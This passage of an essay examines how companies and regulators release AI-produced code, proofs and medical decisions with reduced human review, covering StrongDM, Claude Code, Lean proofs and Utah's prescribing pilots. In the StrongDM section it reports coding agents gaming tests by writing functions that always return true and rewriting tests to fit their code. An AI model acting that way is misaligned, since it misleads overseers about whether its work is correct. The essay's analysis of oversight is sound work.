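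FrontierCode shows that much of what an expert reviewer knows can be written down, but each task took a maintainer more than 40 hours. Reading the code would take far less time for a single bug fix. Writing criteria is worthwhile when many results have to meet the same ones, as on a benchmark or in a pipeline that makes the same kind of fix every day.

The maintainers' past decisions were a flawed standard. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, and Cognition reports that its audits often found subtle errors in the accepted versions. In one accepted version, an AI agent found a security vulnerability that the project's reviewers had missed.

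### Criteria that change as people see results

Written criteria can replace a reviewer only if someone can write them before the results exist. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) found that people needed criteria to grade language models' outputs, but that grading led them to define and revise those criteria. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs they had seen, so thinking longer beforehand would not have produced them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* also lists users' changing standards of correctness among the obstacles to checking an agent's work.

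In Yan's experiment, a third group of participants set a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far. Overall, they blocked about 40% of such actions, roughly 20 percentage points less than the people who had set no rules and decided every case. Yan had added participants to this group after the random assignment ended, which weakens the comparison. Still, setting rules beforehand didn't guarantee stricter control, because most of the rules postponed the decision.

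A change in an engineer's criteria may be an improvement or an inconsistency. If she starts rejecting fixes that silently round invoice totals after she first notices one, she has learned something about what customers need. If she stops rejecting badly named variables at four o'clock, she may only be tired. The company could tell these apart by mixing some of the earliest fixes, unmarked, back into the pile a week later. If she rejects all the ones that round totals, her standard has changed. If she accepts some fixes and rejects nearly identical ones, her verdicts are inconsistent, and an AI judge trained on them would learn that inconsistency.

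The accounting company's engineers should therefore grade a few hundred real fixes before settling the criteria for automatic release, then regrade the earliest ones using the final criteria. If the agent later starts producing a kind of fix that nobody has graded, the criteria may need to change again.

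## Software and mathematics produced without a person inspecting the work

Some teams already release work that nobody has read. In software they rely on automated tests and AI judges, and in mathematics they can rely on a proof checker, which is far more dependable. In all the cases below, people still decided what to make, in varying detail.

### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM sells software that controls who can log in to a company's servers and databases. In July 2025 its chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, formed a three-person team to see how far it could get without writing any code by hand. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) called the result a software factory and gave it the rules that people must not write or review the code.

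The agents soon began taking shortcuts. An agent told to make a narrow test pass could write a function that always returns "true". Adding more tests didn't solve this, because an agent that can edit the codebase can also rewrite a test to suit its code. The team therefore started writing scenarios, which describe a user's task from beginning to end. It often keeps them outside the codebase, where the agents writing the software cannot see them. In a scenario for a product like StrongDM's, a new employee might ask for access to a spreadsheet, get a manager's approval, and lose access on leaving the company.

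Simulated users work through the scenarios again and again, and a language model judges whether each run would have satisfied a real user. The team's measure of quality is

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs.

If 200 scenarios were run 50 times each and 9,700 of the 10,000 runs were satisfactory, the score would be 97%. But a buyer would also need to know which scenarios failed. If all 300 failures came from six scenarios in which a dismissed employee should lose access, the product would not be fit to sell.

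Thousands of such runs an hour would exceed the usage limits of the outside services that StrongDM's software connects to, and causing some failures on a live service would be dangerous. The team therefore built working replicas of six services, including Slack, Jira and the login service Okta. Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, explains in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026) that coding agents built the replicas from the services' public documentation. He compares the hidden scenarios to aggressive testing by an outside quality team, which was always effective but expensive.

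The people write specifications, choose scenarios and watch the scores. Willison found that the team's public release of Attractor, the coding agent at the centre of the factory, consists of three files of detailed specification and no code. Users are supposed to give the files to their own coding agent.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the builder and the inspector are the same kind of technology and may share blind spots. Hiding the scenarios does not solve this, because if the agent and the judge both assume that removing someone from a group also ends their open sessions, the judge will pass software that leaves that person logged in. The replicas could also hide this kind of error. Where Slack behaves differently from its documentation, a product might work with the replica but fail with Slack.

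The team partly addressed the problem with replicas. Jay Taylor, who created them, required each one to work with the most popular existing programs for connecting to the real service. Other people had written those programs and used them with the real service, so the programs provided a test from outside the factory. The test would not cover behaviour that the programs never use.

The Stanford article also objects that existing law assumes somebody looked at the work, and here nobody did. It asks who would be liable if unread code let the wrong person in: the three engineers, the developer of the model, or the company that sold the product. The seller seems the obvious candidate, since it chose not to have the code read. It is harder to say what a careful seller should have done, because no industry standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score and no audit method covers software that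 agents test against replicas. The article also predicts that when such software fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it. Whether that comes true depends on how well agents can diagnose code that people have never read.

McCarthy's account shows that a small team could work this way, but it includes no defect rate or comparison with reviewed code, so readers can't judge from it how safe the product was. The cost is also uncertain. McCarthy suggests that a factory has room for improvement if it spends less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models. Willison calculates that spending $1,000 a day would add $20,000 a month per engineer, and finds the method much less interesting at that price.

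Four weeks after McCarthy's post, the security company Delinea (2026) announced that it had completed its purchase of StrongDM. The announcement is about StrongDM's product for granting and withdrawing access, which Delinea planned to combine with its own. A company can buy a product without endorsing how the product's engineers write code, so the sale is not evidence for or against the factory.

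### How the Claude Code team reviews changes

Anthropic's Claude Code team has kept human approval for some changes and dropped it for others. Wang (2026) reports in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. The team wants most pull requests (proposed code changes) to go through with at most one person involved, who can be the author. To make sure this saves time overall, the team tracks how often it has to undo a change and how often something breaks for users.

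Most checking happens before a person looks. Claude runs the tests, and another agent reads the change without having seen the conversation that produced it. Once the author opens a pull request, standard automated tests run, several agents search for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on whether each reported bug is real. A separate AI review looks for security flaws. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the change.

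A classifier then decides how many people must approve. A Japanese summary of the post, @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, lists the levels of risk.

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions that the team can switch off | None |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, caching, the automatic updater, the model's standing instructions | One |
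| High | The riskiest code | Two |

Another classifier can require human review even when the risk level does not, and some parts of the code always require it. After approval, the checks run again on the latest version of the whole codebase. Anthropic's employees normally use new features before customers do, and the team can switch off a faulty feature without releasing a new version.

Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The number of reverts may still have risen. If merged pull requests exactly doubled and the share reverted fell by exactly 40%, there would be 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 times as many reverts. Better models may explain part of the improvement, and so may the switches, since a team that can turn off a bad feature may not need to revert the change. Anthropic sells an AI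 code reviewer, and the figures have no comparison group. Still, the figures make it unlikely that having machines do most of the reading caused a large and immediate drop in quality.

The team says it lacks a circuit breaker, a mechanism that would automatically require more human approvals whenever reverts or incidents increased. According to @IT, the team's engineers want one before they let more changes through without a person's approval. For now, the author of a change and an engineer on weekly duty watch the revert and incident rates and respond. In the accounting company's pipeline, a circuit breaker could make all display fixes wait for an engineer if customers reported faults in more than 2% of one week's display fixes, until someone found the cause.

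The AI reviewer has also caused trouble. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair in a single night. About 59% of the places the reviewer kept flagging were code that had been there at the first review, so it was finding old bugs a few at a time. The team changed the rules for repeat reviews, and the share of pull requests that passed after one round rose from 65% to 78%. That saves time, but because the reviewer had missed bugs in first rounds before, a pass after one round does not show that none are left.

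The team tests its reviewer every day on past changes that caused incidents or needed reverting. In *The 80% Threshold*, Vaughan (2026) reports that in a retrospective by Anthropic, automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents. This doesn't support his inference that the other two thirds required human judgment, because all the bugs had already got past whatever human review the code received at the time. The figure suggests that the AI reviewer would have added something to the old process, but it doesn't measure how much human review would add now.

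Anthropic keeps a person responsible even for changes that nobody else reads. The Claude Code team's rule is "You land it, you own it", so whoever merges a small or medium change normally repairs it if it fails. Nobody on the team has a complete mental model of the codebase, and the team thinks nobody needs one. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that other programmers are testing this claim. Engineers who want to understand part of the code ask Claude to write an explanation. The ownership rule answers part of the Stanford article's objection because a named person has to deal with the failure, but that person may start learning how the code works only after it has failed.

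Anthropic recommends more human approval to its customers than it requires of itself. Its guide *ai in the pr review loop* tells them to require approval from a code owner, the person responsible for that part of the code, who judges whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable. The AI reviewer Anthropic sells reports findings and leaves the approval to people. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a review costs $15 to $25 on average, so a company that replaced an engineer's $15 check with an AI review would save her time but no money.

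Other companies let AI systems approve code. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes up to seven specialised AI reviewers and a coordinator that approves clean changes and blocks seriously faulty ones. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* reports that Intercom, which makes customer-service software, approves more than 19% of its pull requests without a human reviewer. Intercom reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its product's server code and 5.39% of human-written ones. The difference could arise because people kept the harder work. Rewind also repeats Intercom's observation that people had approved every change that ever caused an outage there. The same would be true of any company where people used to approve everything, so it shows only that human approval does not prevent every outage.

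Some direction has moved to agents as well. The technology publisher O'Reilly describes how a member of the Claude Code team scheduled an agent to look for user feedback that had gone unanswered for 24 hours and open a pull request for it. The agent fixed one problem before the colleague who had planned to fix it, and she found out only when her own copy of Claude detected the change. No person picked that task, though a person had decided which feedback the agent should watch and how long it should wait. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) reports that agents on the team also commonly address reviewers' findings, so an author may return to a pull request and find that an agent has already revised it.

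### Whether checking holds back output

If people have to check everything, their time should limit how much a company can release. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in the tenth month. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

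For every 100 pull requests before the target, the percentages in the study imply roughly these numbers.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than before, but output grew much faster. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong. The share of pull requests that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

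The shortage of reviewers caused some delay. Pull requests the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. But the company got around most of the shortage by having people review a smaller share of the code. Catalini and colleagues' model predicts this, because in it a lack of checking does not stop firms from deploying the work.

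The share of changes that the company reverted stayed flat or fell slightly. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but claim no more than that. Reverts do not measure unnoticed defects or code that will be hard to change later. The study describes how review changed over time, but the researchers did not randomly assign pull requests to human or AI review, so it cannot show what the human reviews contributed. The company also had newer code than most and did not limit spending on AI tools.

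*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) seems to conflict with this conclusion. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the year before. Together, three generations of tools raised the number of commits, which are saved sets of changes, by 180%. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

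They attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks in the later stages of production. In their model, the usable output of an agent at any stage is

min(a, φh),

where a is what the agent produces, h is the human time spent on reviewing it, and φ is how much output an hour of review can clear. If an agent writes 100 changes, an engineer has four hours and each hour clears five changes, only 20 are usable. Review stops mattering only if φ becomes infinite.

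The data are consistent with this account but do not establish it, because the need for human review is an assumption of the model. That assumption doesn't describe the company that He and colleagues studied, where about a third of the pull requests had no human review by the end. Demirer and colleagues also count coordination and design decisions as human effort at the later stages. So the effort in short supply could be direction rather than review, if developers write code faster than they find features worth releasing.

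Their estimates do show how little extra code may help when some other human contribution is scarce. They put the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 0.25, which means that AI output is a poor replacement for human effort. Even with unlimited output from the stage before, the output of the next stage can grow by a factor of at most

(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where θ is how strongly that stage responds to what it receives. If θ is 0.5, the limit is 0.5 to the power −1/3, or about 1.26. Unlimited code would then raise the next stage's output by 26%, unless people also did more or the later work became automatic too.

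Release counts can miss improvements, because a team can put three times as many into a release without releasing more often. AI systems may also write longer code for the same job. To see whether the additional software reached users, Demirer and colleagues looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store. Most had more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The new apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them. If the apps were poor, more reviewers would have helped only if they had been willing to reject working apps that nobody wanted.

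### Proofs that nobody has to read

A mathematical proof is easier to delegate to an AI system than a program is, because a proof checker tests every step, whereas software tests cover only a sample of a program's results. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, an author writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from fixed rules, regardless of whether a professor or an untrusted model wrote it.

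Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof in September 2026. In November, the company reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that dozens of agents had written the proof in 11 days under one researcher.

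In October the company Axiom Math did the same for a much longer proof. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the human proof takes up about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, dozens of agents directed by its staff produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. The work exposed errors, most of them minor, that specialists had missed in the published arguments.

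A person therefore doesn't need to judge whether the finished work is correct, and would probably make things worse if she could overrule the checker. Both projects are much weaker evidence about whether people must direct AI systems. People chose the theorems and supervised the agents. Earlier mathematicians had already proved each theorem, so the agents started with a known result and a rough outline of the argument, though they still had to fill in an enormous amount of detail.

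### When the formal statement is wrong

The kernel checks that a proof proves the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what people think it means. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement takes a few lines and uses only ordinary arithmetic. If the statement didn't require positive numbers, it would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and the kernel would reject any attempted proof.

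Mistakes that make a theorem too easy are more dangerous, because the proof still passes. In Lean, for example, subtracting natural numbers never gives a negative result, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who writes "a − b = 0" to mean that a and b are equal also includes every case where a is smaller than b. The classification of finite simple groups leaves much more room for such mistakes. Its statement depends on definitions of 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, and if the definition of one family accidentally included every simple group, the theorem would be trivial. A mathematician checking the result can skip the proof but has to read those definitions and confirm that the proof relies on no unproved assumptions.

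One of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, number 124 on the Erdős Problems website, asks, roughly, whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of certain numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7. In late 2025 Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, produced a proof that Lean accepted. But the statement it had proved allowed 1 to count as a power, since any number to the power zero is 1. Erdős and his co-authors had posed a harder version that excluded 1, and other statements of the problem had omitted that condition. With 1 allowed, the answer followed fairly easily from a known result, and the harder version remained open.

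Neither Aristotle nor Lean made an error, but the proof, like the bug fix that exported the wrong tax year, met a specification that differed from what people wanted. Comparing the formal statement with the original paper revealed the difference. The case shows that whoever confirms the statement needs information from outside the formal proof, including which version mathematicians cared about. An AI system can also make that comparison, so the case does not prove that only a person could have caught the mistake.

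### Which theorems are worth proving

A mathematical statement can be exactly what its author meant and still not be worth proving. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao and the other signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they say companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is only a proxy for the field's real goal, which is understanding.

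Few people needed to know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true. Wiles's proof mattered mainly because it established a deep connection between two areas of mathematics, elliptic curves and modular forms, which other mathematicians could use for their own problems. The number of famous problems solved has been a good measure of progress in understanding because people could usually solve them only by finding ideas of this kind. If a machine produces a correct proof that nobody can follow, mathematicians learn that the theorem is true but may not gain the ideas, and that number is no longer a good measure.

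How often this will happen is an empirical question. AI systems can also explain proofs, and Axiom's agents found errors in the classification, which improved human knowledge of it. A fair test would have some mathematicians study a machine's proof and others study a human proof of similar difficulty, then compare how well each group can use the proof's methods to solve another problem.

The medallists' view of what mathematics is for is a claim about goals, so such a test could not refute it, however capable the prover. Mathematicians have good grounds to set the goals of their field, though they also have careers and prestige at stake, and not everyone who uses a theorem shares their aims. A number theorist who wants to know why a theorem is true will learn almost nothing from the kernel's acceptance of its proof, but an engineer who needs a guarantee that an encryption method is secure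 can rely on that acceptance once she has checked the statement.

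## Medical systems allowed to act without a doctor's approval

A patient can get worse after a good decision or recover after a bad one, so nobody can certify a prescription the way Lean's kernel certifies a proof. Even so, regulators have allowed a few medical systems to give patients results without a doctor's approval, and Utah has agreed to let others prescribe drugs without that approval once they pass certain checks.

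### Tests that read images alone

Diabetes can damage the retina before the patient notices anything wrong, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations, but many miss them. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first device that could give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software produces either a referral to an eye specialist or an instruction to return in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

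Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the device on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They compared its results with those of an independent reading centre, which used more detailed images. Among the 819 people with complete results, the device detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (89.5%). The targets, set in advance, were 85% and 82.5%.

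The device missed 25 people who needed a specialist. Whether that is acceptable depends on what would have happened to them without it. Someone who would not have been examined at all loses little from a missed diagnosis, unless false reassurance makes her skip a later examination. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf et al., 2024) describes a trial that tested whether such a device gets more people examined. The researchers randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI eye test at their clinic or to the usual referral. Everyone in the AI group had an examination within six months, compared with 22% of the others.

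In 2022, regulators in Europe approved ChestLink, a system from the Lithuanian company Oxipit. It writes the final report on a chest X-ray only if it is highly confident that nothing is wrong, and leaves the rest to radiologists. Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, ran it on past X-rays of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. The system flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, or 99.1%, but cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones. It would therefore have reported on 130 X-rays by itself and been wrong about 10 of them, or one in 13. That is much less impressive than 99.1%, although only one of the ten had a critical finding, and the radiologists' original reports had missed far more abnormalities.

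England has begun to do something similar with skin cancer. In 2025 its health technology adviser, NICE, said that hospitals could use DERM, made by Skin Analytics, for three years while they gathered more evidence. DERM examines photographs of suspicious moles and can discharge patients without a dermatologist seeing the pictures. NICE's committee thought it might roughly halve the urgent referrals that reach dermatologists, but wanted more evidence about how well it works on black and brown skin.

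### Doctronic's prescription renewals

These devices tell patients whether they need to see a clinician. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system would help decide whether to renew patients' prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first such program approved by any US state. According to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

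The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets the terms on which Doctronic's AI may renew prescriptions. A patient proves her identity and sends a photograph of her pill bottle or an old label, which Doctronic's software checks against Surescripts, a record of the prescriptions that pharmacies have filled. The AI then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. It either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point.

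Human review shrinks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. After that, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. The limit of 250 applies to all drugs together. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* gives it as 250 prescriptions in each drug class, but the agreement contains no such rule.

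The agreement lists 192 drugs and supplements, including vitamin E, melatonin, antidepressants, birth control, blood-pressure drugs and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances. The state's later description of the list also excludes injections and short courses of antibiotics.

In May 2026 Utah published results for the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* report them as percentages. The figures below apply those percentages to 1,000 requests.

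| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first physician wanted more information, and a second physician approved | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither physician approved it on the information gathered | 22 |
| AI passed the case on, and the physician agreed that it should | 193 |
| AI passed the case on, and the physician thought this overcautious | 87 |

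The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97%. A second physician reviewed a recommendation only if the first had hesitated, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first physicians approved, and had wanted more information as often as the first physicians did, they would have queried about 59 of them.

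The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company needs good results before it can move to the next phase, though that doesn't mean they were lenient. They judged 31% of the AI's escalations overcautious, but the company would also like to escalate less. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises a criticism by the health law scholar Michelle Mello, who in March found no plans for independent evaluation or for publishing the company's own findings. The state has since begun an independent review, which partly answers her criticism.

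In August 2026 Doctronic was still in phase one, when a physician had to approve every renewal, so the pilot had not yet produced any evidence about what happens when the system acts alone. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. In its own analyses, Doctronic used a published risk scale and rated the disagreements between its AI and physicians as minor-to-moderate risk or lower. But physicians could stop a bad renewal, and even if no physician had been checking, 250 patients without serious harm would be compatible with a true rate of serious harm of about one in a hundred.

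### Objections from doctors

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned about the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that a refill is a clinical decision because someone has to check whether the dose still suits the patient, the drug still works and she has side effects. Without that check, she might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

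The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), two officials replied that medical professionals had vetted the plan, that the AI has to ask about the things the board listed, and that a physician was reviewing every renewal. They noted that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. The physician's review is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it does not justify phases two and three, which are meant to reduce that review.

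For those phases, the state relies on a requirement that Doctronic first demonstrate consistent safety. The agreement names the measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no score that the company must reach. Carney and Tipton, writing for the American College of Physicians, urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals unless clear, independently validated evidence shows that such renewals are safe and effective.

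The most specific objection is that the AI lacks access to important medical information. Surescripts shows which prescriptions a patient has filled, but not her kidney tests, her blood pressure or a hospital's recent decision to stop the drug. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state considered requiring Doctronic to obtain a patient's full medical record, but decided that the company should only encourage patients to share the record or accept a free video appointment. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help.

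The state also argued that ordinary renewals are often no better informed than the AI's. A covering doctor might approve a queue of requests after a brief look, and Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the AI with an ideal physician. But the memo concedes that pharmacists and emergency doctors at least see the patient, and that a long-term record matters most for chronic disease, which is what Doctronic treats.

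The state then proposed tighter rules for some drugs. It wanted to take flecainide, which controls heart rhythm, off the list. Before renewing a blood thinner, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding and recent or planned operations, and send the case to a physician if the patient reported any of these. According to the memo, the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory tests, yet the memo also calls for blood tests before the AI renews blood thinners and for patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic. The doctors who complained about the list seem to have been partly right. HealthDay (2026) reports that the state dropped two drugs.

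The American Medical Association objects more broadly. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) that patients are at risk whenever someone makes a clinical decision "without appropriate physician oversight", because medicine also involves judgment, context and accountability. Better results could address the concern about judgment, and better records could address the one about context, but accountability is a question of authority. Doctronic gave critics good reason to raise it by stating in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capping damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The state's agreement with Doctronic had already left patients' legal remedies intact.

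### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Mello also warned of scope creep, in which a company extends a tool after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that he hoped to extend its tool to diabetes drugs and GLP-1s, which the company had left out along with all other injections. Doctronic also told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that AI might soon prescribe for strep throat and recurrent urinary infections.

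By October, Utah had gone from letting AI renew prescriptions to letting it write new ones. Nolla Health's app scores a patient's acne from photographs of the face, asks about the patient's health and chooses among eight creams and gels. It accepts only adults with mild to moderate acne. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* lists pregnancy and a weakened immune system among the conditions that disqualify a patient.

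The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already* cites Nolla's agreement with the state for the details of the opening stage, which lasts four weeks and covers at least 100 patients. Two physicians must approve every prescription during this stage. For the next 400 patients, the app sends prescriptions directly to the pharmacy, and physicians review all of them afterwards. In the final stage, physicians review at least 10% each month. Nolla's founder called the app "the first ever end-to-end AI doctor" in the week it launched, when two physicians had to approve every prescription.

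Unlike Doctronic's agreement, Nolla's has a pass mark. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the app can move to the next stage only if at least 95% of its prescriptions match the physicians' decisions and it misses no "hard stops", cases where it must refer an unsuitable patient to a physician. With 100 patients, it could disagree with the physicians about five harmless choices of cream and still pass, but it would fail if it prescribed to one pregnant patient whom it should have referred. The separate rule for hard stops is sensible because an overall agreement rate counts both kinds of error equally.

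Whether a system passes still depends on how people count the physicians' opinions. Doctronic's renewals would fail a 95% threshold if only the first physician's opinion counted (91%) but pass if either physician's approval was enough (97%). Whoever sets such a threshold should therefore specify what happens when the physicians disagree.

The state seems to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic. Nolla met the licensing board before receiving approval, and the board chose the physician who oversees the reviews. Nolla must also report adverse events within 24 hours. The state's office formed a working group with the board, and the Utah Department of Commerce has announced partnerships with outside evaluators. These steps make it harder for a company to widen its pilot unnoticed, but the state can still approve wider ones. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne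 treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser said that he hopes to treat patients from the age of 13 and is exploring birth control.

### What people still decide

All these systems work within limits that people set before any patient arrived.

| System | What the machine decides | What people decided beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Whether this patient needs an eye specialist | The disease, how severe it must be, and the accuracy required |
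| ChestLink | Whether this X-ray is normal | How confident it must be before it reports alone |
| DERM | Whether this mole needs a dermatologist | Which patients it may assess, and that it may discharge some of them |
| Doctronic | Whether to renew this drug | The list of drugs, the length of a renewal, and what requires a physician |
| Nolla | Which cream to prescribe, if any | The condition, the eight treatments, and who is unsuitable |

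In the terms used for the bug pipeline, people direct these systems at the level of a class of results. The patient also gives some direction by asking for the renewal or opening the acne app. The later stages in Utah would remove a doctor's final evaluation of each prescription before it takes effect. If a doctor finds a mistake a month later, she can correct the next prescription, but the patient may already have finished the pills.

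A prescription can carry a clinician's name without a clinician's approval. Nolla's prescriptions do, though no person writes them. Doctronic's agreement protects the named prescriber from state discipline for relying on the AI, provided the prescriber has no direct contact with the patient. In phase three, a pharmacist may see the name of a licensed physician who has never looked at the case, though the agreement requires Doctronic to mark the renewal as coming from an AI system.

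People still have to make decisions about thresholds after the launch. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians judged so many escalations overcautious. If it renewed all 87 of the overcautious cases in the table of results, it would approve 807 requests in 1,000 instead of 720. But unless it could perfectly distinguish those cases from the 193 that did need a physician, it would also renew some of the 193. Someone has to decide how many of these mistakes are acceptable to get 87 patients their pills sooner. The state's office said that overcaution was welcome in a new system and that it was not rushing to reduce it.

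### Agreement with doctors and patients' health

A high agreement rate shows that the AI usually does what a physician would do with the same information, which makes gross incompetence unlikely. But suppose 20 of 1,000 patients on a blood-pressure drug have failing kidneys and don't know it. Neither the AI nor a physician reading its notes would find out, so both would renew the drug. They would agree in all 1,000 cases, even though the drug may harm 20 of the patients. A second physician reading the same notes would miss the problem too.

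Disagreement between the AI and a physician also doesn't show which one was wrong. Before the pilot, Doctronic compared its AI with physicians in 500 urgent-care video appointments. The leading diagnosis matched in 81% of them, and experts who reviewed the mismatches preferred the AI's performance in 36% of those. The company's own researchers took part in the study, which was about diagnosis rather than renewals. But it illustrates how a system scored on agreement with its reviewers would lose points even when its answer was better than theirs.

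The case for the pilot rests on keeping more patients on their medicines, which agreement doesn't measure. The state cites an estimate that failing to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. If easier renewals kept enough people on their drugs, the AI could improve health even if it made slightly more mistakes than physicians. But Mello pointed out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups. Patients who renew through Doctronic may miss these, so the AI could do harm even if it made fewer mistakes than physicians. Their own doctors may not know about the renewals, because Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their doctors.

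To find out which effect is larger, the state would have to compare patients who can use the AI with similar patients who cannot, preferably by assigning access at random, as Wolf and colleagues did with eye tests. It could track lapsed prescriptions, blood pressure and hospital admissions in both groups. Nolla's effect would be easier to measure because its patients check in every week and worsening acne is visible, but a comparison group would still be needed because acne can clear up by itself. In its update on Doctronic, the state acknowledged that it lacked robust evidence of benefit. It plans to collect most of the data on outcomes in later phases, so it will have to decide whether to reduce physicians' review before it knows whether the renewals make patients healthier.

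## Failures with and without a person at the end

Doctronic's pilot has not yet shown how well its AI performs without a physician's approval. Michigan's unemployment agency provides better evidence, though on a different kind of decision. From 2013 to 2015, the agency used a computer program to accuse people of fraud, sometimes with an investigator involved and sometimes without, and it later reviewed both kinds of accusation.

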